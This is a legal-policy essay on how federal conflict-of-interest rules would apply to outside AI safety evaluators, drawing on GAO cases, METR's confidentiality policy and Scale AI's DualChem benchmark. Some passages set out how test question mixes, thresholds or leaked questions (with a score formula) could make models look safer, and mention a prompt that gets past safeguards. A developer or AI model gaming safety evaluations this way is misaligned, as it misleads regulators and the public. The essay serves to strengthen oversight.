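A conflict of interest can arise from something other than a product or a fee. In January 2004, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded Lockheed Martin a computer services contract with an evaluated cost of about $706 million. Lockheed also owned factories that handled hazardous materials under EPA rules. The agency did not consider this because it was buying computer support, not advice on enforcement.

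The agency said that 70 to 75 percent of the work concerned administrative systems such as payroll. But the contractor could also have to design surveys about pollution and health, and an agency witness conceded that Lockheed would have a clear conflict if it surveyed an area containing one of its own plants. That was enough for GAO to sustain the protest in *Science Applications International Corporation* (2004). The agency's label for the contract didn't matter, since some of the tasks could affect Lockheed's legal position.

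GAO's *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006) extended the inquiry to a contractor's customers. The Defense Information Systems Agency had given ITT Industries a $33.8 million order for advice on how the military should use and share the radio spectrum. ITT made radio equipment and sold it worldwide, including to foreign governments that compete with the US military for frequencies, so its advice could help or hurt its own sales, its competitors' sales and its customers' use of what they had bought. GAO faulted the agency for ignoring the customers, "whose ongoing satisfaction is a significant factor" in ITT's financial success.

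This is probably the most important passage in any of these decisions for AI evaluators. Northrop and Lockheed had their own products and factories to protect, but an evaluator usually has neither, and its main commercial interest is keeping its customers.

### How direct and how large the effect is

The largest sums appear in GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), which lawyers usually call *Aetna*. A consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, helped the military's civilian health program choose a company to manage care in California and Hawaii under a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. The winner, QualMed, planned to give a sister company of Lewin a subcontract worth about $183 million. GAO treated the sister companies as one organization when judging the conflict of interest.

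Nobody showed that Lewin's staff had favored QualMed. GAO still found that the conflict could not be mitigated, because the subcontract was so large, the agency had long relied on Lewin, and the cost estimates were largely subjective. Once the facts establish a conflict, GAO presumes that it did harm unless the agency avoided or adequately mitigated it. GAO recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract and, if otherwise appropriate, give the work to Foundation Health, which had scored almost the same as QualMed.

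The presumption doesn't apply to trivial conflicts. In an earlier round of the same purchase, a different sister company of Lewin was to supply software worth about 0.06 percent of a bidder's price, a role GAO called minimal.

The 1998 case RMG Systems is closer to AI testing. As Szeliga describes it, the Defense Department hired a company to inspect the safety of trucking firms, and the company's affiliate already sold safety ratings to many of those firms. GAO denied the protest. The affiliate charged a single $300 fee and had no continuing relationship with the truckers, so the inspector had little to gain by pleasing them. An AI evaluator that collects large fees from a developer every year could not rely on either point.

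Other cases in Szeliga's guide concern how directly the contractor would benefit. In 1996, GAO upheld the Energy Department's decision to exclude a bidder from work on renewable energy projects, because the bidder's subcontractor was helping to develop a technology that the program might fund. In a 2006 case, a contractor's owner had sold his share of a company that the contractor would have to judge. The buyer was paying in installments, and a bad review could have hurt the buyer's ability to pay, so the conflict remained after the sale. Similarly, an evaluator that has stopped working for a developer may still be waiting for its last payment.

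Agencies have also tried to estimate how often a conflict would arise. In the Alion case, the agency estimated that conflicts would affect 7.3 percent of the contract effort. It based this estimate on a three-page document written with admittedly "limited knowledge" of ITT. GAO rejected the estimate, partly because the tasks were too closely connected to separate the conflicted ones in advance.

The same agency made a similar mistake on another contract with ITT, first estimating that no more than 15 percent of the work would be conflicted. After Alion won a protest, the agency examined ITT's products, customers and competitors, along with every project from the previous year, and raised its estimate to nearly a third. It planned to give that work to subcontractors separated from ITT by firewalls. Alion protested again and lost in a September 2006 GAO decision, also titled *Alion Science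 & Technology Corporation*.

Lockheed kept its EPA contract in much the same way. The agency reviewed Lockheed's regulated activities and promised to check each new task for conflicts before assigning it. SAIC protested again, but that protest failed in GAO's *Science Applications International Corporation* (2004), four months after SAIC won its earlier protest. A sustained protest may therefore only force the agency to investigate properly. Once it has, GAO will overturn the agency's decision only if it is unreasonable or lacks support in the record.

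### Whether section 9.505-3 covers a safety test

In Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *9.505-3 Providing evaluation services* bars agencies from hiring a contractor to judge its own or a competitor's "offers for products or services" unless adequate safeguards keep the judging objective.

The word "offers" creates a difficulty for AI safety testing. In the FAR, an offer is a response to a solicitation that would bind the bidder if the government accepted it. Releasing a model to the public is not such an offer. If CAISI hired an evaluator to test how well that model answers questions about nerve agents, and no agency was considering buying the model, there would be no offer to evaluate.

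There is a good case for reading the section literally. The drafters used a broader term, "technical evaluations," elsewhere in the subpart but not here. The Court of Federal Claims has also described this type of conflict in the section's own words. In *AAR Manufacturing, Inc. v. USA*, a case about a contract for air-cargo pallets, Hertling (2020) wrote that impaired objectivity may arise when a contractor evaluates its own offers or a competitor's. Szeliga found only one case that had applied the section to a private contractor by 2006, *Aetna*, in which Lewin was judging actual bids.

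Read literally, the section might not apply even if an agency wanted to buy a model and hired the invented evaluator to compare bids from developers A and B, because the evaluator would be judging its customers' offers, not its own or a competitor's.

The section's purpose is to keep contractors from judging matters in which they have a stake, which supports a broader reading. In *Aetna*, GAO had already gone slightly beyond the section's wording, because the offer was QualMed's and Lewin's sister company would have received only a subcontract. Safety test results can also inform later purchasing decisions. The exercises in the PURVIS case were meant to assess the readiness and effectiveness of the Navy's surface forces, but GAO found that the resulting reports also informed the Navy's purchasing. Similarly, officials choosing a chatbot for their agency might well look up its safety scores.

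The literal reading is probably the better one, but it doesn't exempt the evaluator from the conflict rules. Northrop argued that its work for the Navy was outside the procurement process. GAO found this untrue, and added that a company assessing its own systems was a "classic example" of impaired objectivity whether or not the assessment was part of a purchase. Under the general rule in section 9.505, conflicts may also arise in situations the section doesn't expressly cover, and the FAR's definition of an OCI doesn't mention offers.

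Only the general rule therefore applies to a safety test of a model that the government isn't buying. Where section 9.505-3 applies, the agency needs safeguards before it can award the contract. Under the general rule, the contracting officer first decides whether the potential conflict is significant, and an officer who reasonably decides that it isn't can award the contract without safeguards. The 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would remove most of the doubt, because its definition of impaired objectivity covers "financial or other interests" and any incentive to give advice that isn't impartial, and doesn't mention offers.

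### The nuclear regulator's stricter rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission often needs advice from engineers whose other customers are the companies it licenses. Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act requires these engineers to disclose possible conflicts. It also bars the commission from signing an agreement for research, evaluation or technical support until it has found either that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided it. If no conditions could avoid the conflict, the commission must reject the bidder, unless it decides that hiring the bidder is in the best interests of the United States. Even then, it must add conditions to reduce the conflict.

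One example in the commission's purchasing rules would worry an AI evaluator. A company bids to analyze a reactor component while doing similar analysis for the reactor's manufacturer. The commission would normally refuse to hire it, because the work for the manufacturer could bias its judgment and other qualified companies are available. The rules also bar a contractor working for the commission at a licensed plant from seeking or performing work in the same technical area for the plant's operator, both during the job and for a year afterward.

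These rules don't exclude every company that has worked for a licensee. The overlap between the two jobs matters most, so a firm that trains a utility's accountants could still advise the commission on pipe corrosion.

The nuclear commission's rule differs from Subpart 9.5 mainly in its default. Under the FAR, the contracting officer must award the contract to the winning bidder unless a conflict can't be avoided or mitigated, whereas the commission can't award it without a favorable finding. In one FAR example that comes close to the nuclear rule, a contractor that helps a regulator develop a licensing system and process the applications should not advise any of the applicants during the work or for a reasonable period afterward.

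If CAISI followed the nuclear rule, it would normally refuse an evaluator that was testing the same model for the same dangers on the developer's behalf. But the nuclear example depends on other qualified companies being available to do the work. With so few capable evaluators, an agency testing AI models might have to use the best-interests exception so often that it became the ordinary way of hiring.

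### Applying the test to the invented evaluator

A hypothetical evaluator receives $3 million a year from developer A and $1 million from developer B, and its government contract requires it to test both companies' newest models.

The evaluator has wide discretion, because it chooses the tasks, decides when to stop looking for dangerous abilities and judges whether the results are worrying. Its findings would directly affect two of its customers, since a bad report could delay a release or frighten off buyers. The amounts are far from trivial, since each year A pays 10,000 times the $300 fee in the trucking case. A contracting officer who found no potential conflict here would struggle to defend that decision.

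**Favor toward a paying client.** Suppose a harsh report would make a developer 20 percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator would expect to lose $600,000 a year from a harsh report on A and $200,000 from one on B, so it has a reason to be lenient with both, but a stronger one with A. If it were equally lenient with both, the ranking of the models would still be correct, and an official who looked only at the ranking would not notice the leniency.

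**Harshness toward a client's rival.** In the PURVIS case, GAO also worried about the systems that Northrop had not made, at least 30 of which came from four of its competitors. Northrop thus had a possible reason to favor or disfavor at least 42 of the 59 systems, or about 71 percent. GAO considered the risk greater because the Navy expected comparisons between competing products.

The hypothetical evaluator doesn't sell models, so B is not its competitor. It would have a motive to mark B down only if it thought a poor score for B would please A, its larger customer. That motive is weaker than Northrop's, and B's own fees give the evaluator a reason to score B well. Adding models from developers that pay the evaluator nothing would not remove the problem. If the government tested ten models, two of them from customers, a low score for any of the other eight would make the customers' models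 look better.

An evaluator has a clearer motive for bias when one of its investors competes with the developer it is assessing. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which has agreed to assess Anthropic's rival OpenAI. If Goodfire did similar work under a federal contract, the contracting officer would have to find out how much influence Anthropic has over it. The companies in *Aetna* had the same parent and shared three of their four directors, so it isn't clear that GAO would treat a minority investor the same way.

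**Hope of future contracts.** An evaluator may also want to please a developer that has not yet hired it. The Energy Department excluded the renewable energy bidder partly because of an agreement that the bidder's subcontractor was still negotiating. In the trucking case, GAO considered whether the inspector could expect more business for its affiliate. Future income can therefore be a source of bias, at least when there is specific evidence that it may come.

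A vague hope of future work from developers is unlikely to be enough to establish a conflict. In the cargo-pallet case, a rival argued that Taber Extrusions, which had helped to design a new pallet for the Air Force, would have little incentive to improve the design or control quality if it also won the production contract. Hertling rejected this as speculation without "hard facts", noting that the Air Force had not yet awarded the contract. For an AI evaluator, a draft agreement or a submitted bid would be a hard fact, but a general wish to work for every leading developer would not. According to GAO in *Aetna*, the hard facts need to show that the conflict exists, but the protester doesn't have to prove its effect.

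The government may also be a future customer. Alarming results could persuade officials to buy more tests, which would give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh on every developer. The FAR's current definition doesn't fit this problem well, because it concerns a contractor's "other activities or relationships" and this incentive comes from the contract itself. Under the 2025 proposal, an agency could limit a contractor's future contracts when the expectation of future work might impair its current work.

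### Dependence on free access

METR and AVERI take no money from developers, but they accept model access, computing credits or both. Suppose the invented evaluator gave up its fees from A and instead received $1 million a year in free computing, along with early access to unreleased models.

The FAR's definition covers relationships in general and doesn't require payment. In its September 2006 decision on ITT, GAO wrote that a conflict arises whenever a contractor exercises judgment on matters that could affect its other interests. This test is easy to apply to free computing because computing has a market price. If A withdrew it, the evaluator would have to find $1 million elsewhere or do less research. Early access has no clear price, but without it the evaluator could lose grants, staff, and its knowledge of the newest models.

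However, the interests in these decisions were commercial or legal: sales, subcontracts, fees and exposure to regulation. Szeliga describes impaired objectivity as a matter of economic incentive. Treating access alone as a disqualifying conflict would also rule out every evaluator of unreleased models, because nobody can test such a model unless the developer provides it.

The government can arrange access for its test directly with the developer, which would leave the developer with less power over the evaluator. But the developer could still punish an unwelcome report by cutting off the access the evaluator uses for its own research. A contracting officer could reasonably ask who can withdraw that access, on what grounds, and how much of the evaluator's other work would stop. An evaluator that takes no cash from the developer could fail the conflict-of-interest test on those facts, although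 access alone didn't decide any of the cases described here.

### Whether reputation is enough

An evaluator might reply that it has more to lose by being lenient than by being honest, because being caught covering up a developer's failings even once could destroy its business. Governments and donors pay for findings they can trust, and developers gain little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody believes.

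The invented evaluator's accounts give some support to this argument. Going easy on A would save the evaluator an expected $600,000 a year. If the government and the donors found out and left, the evaluator would lose their $8 million a year. Leniency would therefore cost the evaluator more than it saved, on average, if the chance of exposure were higher than 7.5 percent.

The chance of exposure depends on the form the leniency takes. Falsifying a score is risky because another team could run the same questions and get a different result. An evaluator that stops searching too early is much less likely to be caught, because somebody would have to discover the ability it missed and then show that a competent tester would have found it. Concern for reputation can also encourage leniency, since developers choose many of their own assessors and might avoid an evaluator known for being difficult.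 Experiments with auditors' pay also suggest that concern for reputation doesn't always keep auditors honest when the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

In *Aetna*, the health agency's lawyer had approved the conflict plan partly because he trusted the companies and their counsel. GAO answered that confidence in a contractor's honesty can't remove or reduce a conflict. It compared the situation to an official accepting a gift from a company seeking a contract, which is generally improper however honest the official is.

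That rules out appeals to good character, but the argument from reputation is about incentives, which GAO did consider in the trucking case. A contracting officer could consider reputation when judging how strong an evaluator's motive for bias is. Reputation deserves some weight if the evaluator publishes enough for others to repeat its tests, and very little if the findings rest on confidential access and the judgment of a few people.

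## When an evaluator writes the tests or holds confidential information

An evaluator that writes a government test to be used on its own clients creates a risk of biased ground rules, and one that learns a developer's or the government's confidential information creates a risk of unequal access to information. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has a section on each problem. Both sections seem to have been written for companies that sell equipment and services to agencies, so neither fits AI testing exactly.

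### Writing specifications and work statements

Section 9.505-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers contractors that write the terms of a future purchase. If a contractor writes the complete specification for an existing product and the agency uses that specification to run a competition, the contractor can't supply the product for a reasonable period. That period must last at least as long as the first production contract. The restriction is meant to stop contractors from writing specifications around their own products and to spare agencies accusations of favoritism.

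A similar ban covers work statements, which describe the system or service an agency wants. It extends to contractors that only help draft a work statement, and to those whose material leads to one "directly, predictably, and without delay". The ban doesn't apply if the contractor is the only source, if it took part in design and development, or if more than one contractor helped prepare the work statement.

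The FAR makes an exception for development work because agencies normally hire the firms that have done the most advanced work in a field, and those firms build on what they already know. It treats their head start as unavoidable and does not consider it unfair.

It is unclear whether these rules allow an evaluator that designs a test protocol to win a contract to run it. In one FAR example, a company plans a training curriculum, the agency puts it into a request for proposals, and the company can't win the contract to teach it. In another, a company that develops new electronic equipment and writes specifications based on that work may supply the equipment. A protocol assembled from familiar methods looks more like the curriculum, while a new way of measuring chemical risk looks more like the equipment. Most evaluators could probably find something new in their protocols to argue that the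 equipment example applies.

Section 9.505-2 also limits only what the author may later supply. An evaluator that doesn't sell models could write a government test and advise developer A on how to pass it without violating the section's wording. Section 9.505-1 does bar a contractor that directs the engineering of a system from consulting for a company that supplies it. Its list of engineering activities includes developing test requirements and evaluating test data, but the section applies only to a contractor that performs substantially all of the listed activities, which few evaluators would do.

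The closest match is the FAR's licensing example, in which a regulator's contractor may not advise license applicants. A contracting officer could apply the same reasoning to an evaluator that writes a government benchmark (a standardized test for AI models) or proposes the score that should concern officials.

### How a sound test can favor a client

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator writes a 600-question test of dangerous chemistry knowledge, covering synthesis and purification. Developer A's model answers 70 percent of synthesis questions and 40 percent of purification questions correctly. Developer B's model gets 50 percent on synthesis and 60 percent on purification. Which model scores higher overall depends on how many questions cover each topic.

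| Mix of questions | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 synthesis, 200 purification | 60% | 53% |
| 200 synthesis, 400 purification | 50% | 57% |

On this test, a high score counts against a developer because it means the model answers more questions about dangerous chemistry correctly. An evaluator that wanted to protect A, its largest customer, would write more purification questions. Each question could be accurate and well written, so a chemist who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

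The choice of threshold has a similar effect. On DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, the best models scored about 67 percent. If officials set the danger threshold at 60 percent, they would flag those models, but at 70 percent they would flag none. An evaluator that recommends the threshold after seeing the scores is in effect choosing which companies' models fail, and some of those companies may be its clients.

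### DualChem and Scale AI's other business

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains how Scale made the test. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. CAISSI and other government experts advised on the test's scope and its taxonomy, the set of categories that the questions cover. To measure how much the models help people, Scale also gave the tasks to participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 percent without a model and about 48 percent with one.

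Scale has several interests in how developers perform on a test like this. It became known for preparing training data for AI developers, including Google and OpenAI, as Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale, without voting rights. Meta still held the stake in December 2026, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, is chairman of Scale and Meta's chief AI officer. Scale's clients include Meta and the Defense Department.

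Some of Meta's competitors cut back their work with Scale after the deal. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to wind down its reliance on Scale before Meta invested. But Verdict quoted OpenAI's finance chief as saying the company would keep Scale as one of many suppliers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among the customers of the Scale team that helps developers refine and evaluate their models. Scale had just cut dozens of jobs from that team, but a spokesman said the company was still investing in the business. The size of each developer's account isn't public.

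Scale also sells its own AI systems. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. Scale is pursuing government agencies, among other customers.

### What the rules would require of Scale

Scale built DualChem under a research agreement that Subpart 9.5 doesn't cover. If CAISSI had bought the same work under a procurement contract, the contracting officer would have had to consider each of these interests separately.

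The most familiar problem would arise if an agency used DualChem results in a competition to buy AI systems and Scale bid its own, because Scale would be competing under a test it helped write. One benchmark is hardly a complete specification, but it could easily be material that leads directly to a work statement. In a similar FAR example, a company that writes performance criteria for computer equipment can't compete in the first purchase based on them. Purchasing is a plausible use for such tests, since Sehwag suggests that independent assessments can help "procurement teams" understand how models behave.

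Meta's stake is harder to judge. It gives Scale no share of Meta's value, so if Meta's models did well on DualChem, Scale would gain only indirectly, by keeping a customer and pleasing its largest investor. Meta's lack of voting rights limits its formal power, but that is less reassuring when Scale's chairman, Wang, runs AI at Meta. A contracting officer would want to know whether he can direct the benchmark team or see the questions.

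The licensing example suggests banning Scale from advising its developer clients during the government work and for a reasonable time afterward. If the ban covered everything Scale does for developers, it would shut down one of Scale's main businesses, and Scale might well give up the government work instead. But the FAR also supports a narrower ban. In its submarine example, a company that directs the engineering of the powerplant can't supply powerplant parts but can still supply the navigation system. Similarly, Scale could keep preparing code or legal documents for developers to train their models on, but couldn't supply them with chemistry data or advise them on chemical safety.

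The FAR would also require the restriction to end on a specific date or after an identifiable event, such as CAISSI's retirement of the question set.

Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the test data is "held out", so models can't learn the questions in advance. The government's advice on the taxonomy could prevent the kind of slant in the example with A and B if officials also approved the number of questions in each category. After Meta invested, Scale said it remained independent and would protect clients' data, according to BitDegree's *OpenAI Steps Back as Meta Takes 49% Stake in Scale AI*.

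Neither Fenkell in that interview nor Sehwag in the announcement mentioned a firewall between the staff who wrote the benchmark and those who prepare training data, or a limit on Scale's later work for developers. Scale may have such measures without having announced them. They matter because withholding the questions protects the test from everyone except Scale, which also produces material that developers use to train and refine their models.

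The original plan would have tied the tests even more closely to Scale's sales. In February 2025, Scale AI announced that developers could take the jointly designed tests with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. The arrangement could have saved the government the cost of building its own testing operation, but it would have given Scale a reason to help design tests that developers were willing to take. Developers could also have withheld their worst results from the government.

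Scale has done similar work for the military. FedScoop also reported that the Defense Department selected Scale in 2024 for a one-year contract to devise a way of testing the department's language models. If that was an ordinary procurement contract, Subpart 9.5 applied to it, and Meta's later investment in Scale would matter to any follow-on work.

### Seeing other companies' secrets

Section 9.505-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) covers contractors that need other companies' proprietary information to do a government job. With an agency's backing, a contractor can get material that companies would normally refuse to share, and could then use it to compete. In the FAR's example, an agency hires a company to study the use of lasers in communications and plans to ask other laser firms to share their research with that company.

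A contractor that gains such access while advising or assisting an agency must sign an agreement with each company whose information it sees. It must protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and use it only for the purpose the company supplied it for. The contracting officer must collect copies of the agreements and make sure the parties have properly executed them. The section doesn't protect information that a company volunteers without limits on its use, or that is freely available elsewhere. A developer that volunteers a model should therefore put limits on its use in writing before sharing it.

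CAISI already receives much of this kind of information. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that three developers had agreed to let the center test their models before release, including in classified environments. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reported that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. An outside evaluator that helped with this work could learn when a company plans to release a model, what the model can do, and which of its safeguards fail, all of which would be useful to a rival developer.

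Developers take this risk seriously. After Meta invested in Scale, they paused or reconsidered their business with Scale without waiting for evidence of a leak. Verdict reported that they feared sharing proprietary data with Scale could expose their strategies. Section 9.505-4 states that its restrictions "encourage companies to provide" information, which implies that companies might otherwise withhold it. CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a developer that distrusts the evaluator could refuse access, and the government would lose the evidence it needed.

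A strict ban on other uses, however, can keep evaluators from finding weaknesses in other models. Suppose a tester working for the government discovers that a certain kind of prompt gets past developer A's safeguards. If the tester later tries the same prompt on developer B's model, B may be able to fix a dangerous weakness before release, but the tester has used A's information for a purpose A never approved. A sensible agreement would let evaluators reuse general testing methods while keeping each model's particular weaknesses confidential, although the two won't always be easy to separate.

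### Leaked questions and classified warnings

An evaluator can also pass information from its government work to developers. Section 9.505-4 is a poor fit for this problem because it protects other companies' information, not the government's. Another FAR provision covers the unfair advantage a bidder for a federal contract gains by holding certain procurement secrets, but a developer that uses leaked safety questions to prepare a model for public release isn't bidding for a contract. The agency would therefore have to protect its questions through a clause in the evaluator's contract, as the Energy Department does with its unpublished information.

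A modest leak can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model answers half of a 600-question test correctly. Its developer then obtains 120 of the questions and trains the model to answer those perfectly, with no change in its ability on the rest. The model now gets all 120 leaked questions and 240 of the other 480 right, which raises its score from 50 to 60 percent. In general, if *p* is the model's true score and *f* is the fraction of questions that leaked, the new score is *p*(1 − *f*) + *f*.

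On a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer might prefer to train the model to refuse the leaked questions so that it looks safer. The same formula applies to refusals.

| Leaked questions | Score, if truly 50% | Refusal rate, if truly 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 60 | 55% | 28% |
| 120 | 60% | 36% |
| 300 | 75% | 60% |

Leaking 120 questions almost doubles the refusal rate but doesn't make the model more cautious with any other question. On DualChem, leaking about 204 questions, roughly a third of the test, would be enough to raise a model from the average score to the best.

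An agency could check for leaks by writing 200 new questions of equal difficulty and keeping them from the evaluator. A model that scored 60 percent on the old questions and 50 percent on the new ones would look suspicious, because chance differences between sets of these sizes are typically about 4 percentage points. A 5-point gap would be very weak evidence of a leak, so a leak of 60 questions could easily go undetected.

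Test questions can leak without anyone copying a file. A chemist who wrote questions for the government might later write training examples for a developer and return to the same topics out of habit. Running the test can also expose the questions, because many leading models run only on computers that their developers control or rent, and the evaluator has to send the questions there. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a research agreement with a nonprofit that makes software for secure computing across organizational boundaries. Such software could in principle hide the questions from the developer while the model answers them, but it wouldn't stop the evaluator's own staff from passing them on.

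Classified information has much stronger legal protection, because federal law forbids evaluators from revealing it to people without clearance. But an evaluator can use a secret without revealing it. For example, an evaluator who learns which chemical weapon most worries officials might advise a client to strengthen its safeguards on that subject without saying why.

That advice might make the client's model safer, which is what the government wants. It is unfair because only one developer receives it, and officials could fix that by briefing cleared staff at every developer. Sharing test questions with every developer, however, would ruin the test. An evaluator's contract should therefore have separate terms for threat information and test questions.

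### METR's six confidentiality levels

METR has to keep the secrets of competing developers and of governments separate. In February 2026, METR described a policy that sorts information by sensitivity into six levels, from public to internally siloed. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know the details, such as which developer made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename like "playful-panda". Only they can generate or read the model's answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's code that other staff can't open.

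METR marks documents and chat channels with their level so that staff don't have to rely on memory. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns of less obvious leaks, such as a sensitive meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a bet on a public prediction market by someone with inside knowledge. Even saying that METR has no access to a model can be a leak, because it helps outsiders work out which models it can access. The organization logs and reviews mistakes and near misses.

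Outside experts advise METR on security, and its security measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. In a Type I review, an auditor judges whether an organization's controls are well designed as of a given date. In a Type II review, which METR did not mention, the auditor also tests whether the controls work over a period of months.

These measures would cover much, but not all, of what section 9.505-4 requires. METR's description deals mainly with who can see information. It doesn't cover what researchers may do after they finish testing one developer's model, or whether they must wait before testing a rival's. A researcher who changes projects can lose access to a file but still remember what was in it.

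The system isn't meant to prevent impaired objectivity. An evaluator could keep every secret and still be too lenient with a developer whose access it needs. Confidentiality may even help the developer, because outsiders can't check a finding based on material they aren't allowed to see. Under METR's rules, staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. This protects trade secrets, but it also keeps individual researchers from warning the public about something alarming in an unreleased model. Whether the public learns of the finding then depends on METR as an organization and on the terms it has agreed with the developer.

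The six levels also apply to METR's funding and its relationships with developers. An agency needs those facts to identify a conflict of interest, so a government contract would have to require an evaluator with a similar policy to disclose some of its normally confidential information to the contracting officer.

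## Disclosure, the contracting officer's decision, and legal challenges

Much of what could bias an evaluator appears only in its client list and accounts, so an agency needs that information before it signs a contract. Sections 9.503 to 9.507 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) set out the procedure for getting and using it. To follow that procedure through one purchase, suppose CAISSI wants to buy the work in the invented case: a protocol for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, applied to the newest models from developers A and B, for $4 million a year.

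### Planning the purchase and warning bidders

The contracting officer has to start looking for potential conflicts as early as possible, ideally before anyone has bid, and should take advice from lawyers and technical specialists. The specialists are especially useful for an AI contract because the officer may not know that many of the leading evaluators have ties to developers, or how much discretion whoever writes a test protocol has.

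The officer should first use information the government already holds and other readily available sources. The FAR suggests the files of other contracting offices, credit ratings, financial journals and business directories. These suit companies with shareholders better than small research nonprofits. An officer checking evaluators would learn more from the evaluators' own websites, several of which describe who funds them.

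If the officer sees a significant potential conflict, they write an analysis for the chief of the contracting office. The analysis must recommend a way to deal with the conflict and include a draft notice to bidders and, if needed, a draft contract clause. The chief weighs the benefits and drawbacks for the government and for bidders, then approves, changes or rejects the plan in writing before the agency publishes the solicitation.

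The notice must describe the conflict as the officer sees it and the restriction the agency wants to place on the winner's later work. CAISSI might warn in its notice that developer clients could impair a bidder's objectivity, and that the winner may not advise any developer on the test until CAISSI retires it. An evaluator that earns most of its fees from such advice would then know not to bid.

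Officers also have reasons to do less. Under the FAR, they should avoid unnecessary delays, burdensome requests for information and excessive paperwork, and they need to document their judgment only when a substantive conflict issue exists. A file with no record of conflicts therefore doesn't show whether the officer looked carefully and found none or never considered them.

Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University, told a Senate committee in *Safeguarding the Homeland* (2024) that some contracting officers never consider conflicts because they lack guidance and training. She said others are so afraid of bid protests that they exclude contractors unnecessarily. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would address the first problem by requiring an officer who finds no likely conflict to record that in the contract file.

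### What bidders have to disclose

A bidder's duty to disclose comes from the agency's notice or standard clause. The Commerce Department's clause, as Tillipman quotes it, covers any facts that "may cause a reasonably prudent person to question the contractor's impartiality", so an appearance of bias is enough to require disclosure. The contractor must also explain what it has done, or plans to do, about the problem.

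That duty is broad, but the contractor interprets it first. An evaluator that believes its free access to developer A's models is harmless might not think to disclose it.

The 2025 proposal would rely less on the contractor's own opinion. Under its standard provision, a bidder must disclose facts about any financial or other interest that could result in an OCI, including interests from the past twelve months and those currently planned. The bidder must name the clients, describe the services, and give the nature and extent of each interest. The disclosure must also cover affiliates and possible subcontractors. By submitting a bid, the bidder represents that the disclosure is complete to the best of its knowledge. If something changes before the award, the bidder has five days to tell the contracting officer.

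The three agencies behind the proposal estimate that 1,781 bidders a year would each make two such disclosures, and that each disclosure would take about an hour. An hour seems too short for an evaluator with several developer clients and a confidentiality agreement with each.

Those agreements could cause a more serious problem, because the proposal would let a bidder withhold information only if disclosing it would violate a law, such as the securities laws. A promise of confidentiality to a developer would not qualify. An evaluator that had agreed to keep a testing relationship secret would have to get the developer's permission to disclose the relationship to the contracting officer or stay out of the competition. Evaluators that hope to win government work would be wise to add an exception for such disclosures to their agreements with developers now.

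None of the proposed wording binds CAISSI yet, because the Part 3 text that the Department of Commerce (2025) adopted, effective January 15, 2026, leaves the subject to "subsequent policy". For now, a Commerce contracting officer who wants a fuller list of clients can ask for it in the notice to bidders, and could borrow the proposal's questions.

A contractor that hides a conflict could lose the contract and future awards and be prosecuted for false statements, according to Tillipman. A false statement about conflicts can also make the contractor liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses plus penalties.

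### McKinsey and the Food and Drug Administration

The consulting firm McKinsey is the best-known recent example of what can go wrong with disclosure. In 2022, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform investigated allegations that McKinsey's work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conflicted with its work for opioid manufacturers, whose products the FDA regulates. Tillipman testified to the committee that year about gaps in the OCI rules. She later told the Senate that the investigation had drawn wide attention to those gaps and that even the appearance of an unmanaged conflict can damage public trust.

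The terms of each contract determined what McKinsey had to tell the FDA. A firm that advises a regulator on running its offices can argue that this work is unrelated to helping a drug company sell its products, and so it has nothing to disclose. That may sometimes be correct, but if the firm decides this privately, the agency has no chance to disagree.

Two requirements of the 2022 Act closely follow the McKinsey allegations. The FAR must include clauses that require contractors to disclose information relevant to potential conflicts. It must also include examples in which a consultant has the same employees work for both a regulatory agency and a company that agency regulates.

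The Federal Register proposal implements both requirements. If its disclosure provision had applied to the FDA's contracts, a contracting officer could have required bidders to disclose client relationships with opioid manufacturers. McKinsey would have had to name those clients whether or not it saw a conflict.

Another of the proposal's examples fits CAISSI better because it doesn't involve a regulator. In that example, a contractor supports an agency on a subject while working for others with a competing interest in it. An evaluator would fit this description well if it measured chemical risks for CAISSI and also helped developer A argue that its model posed little chemical risk.

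Contracting officers are unlikely to ask about an evaluator's AI developer clients unless someone tells them to. Tillipman cites a 2024 GAO report on consultants that work for both the US and Chinese governments. The acquisition rules did not specifically direct agencies to consider contracts with China, so purchasing staff typically didn't collect information about them. The rules don't specifically mention AI developers either.

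### What the invented evaluator would disclose

If CAISSI used the questions in the 2025 proposal, a careful disclosure from the invented evaluator would cover at least these points.

| Fact | Use to the contracting officer |
|---|---|
| A's $3 million a year and the work it pays for | Shows dependence on one client and any overlap with the government's tests |
| B's $1 million a year and the work it pays for | Shows a smaller motive for leniency, and so a risk of unequal treatment |
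| Developer contracts that ended in the past twelve months | Shows payments still due and recent knowledge of a developer's models |
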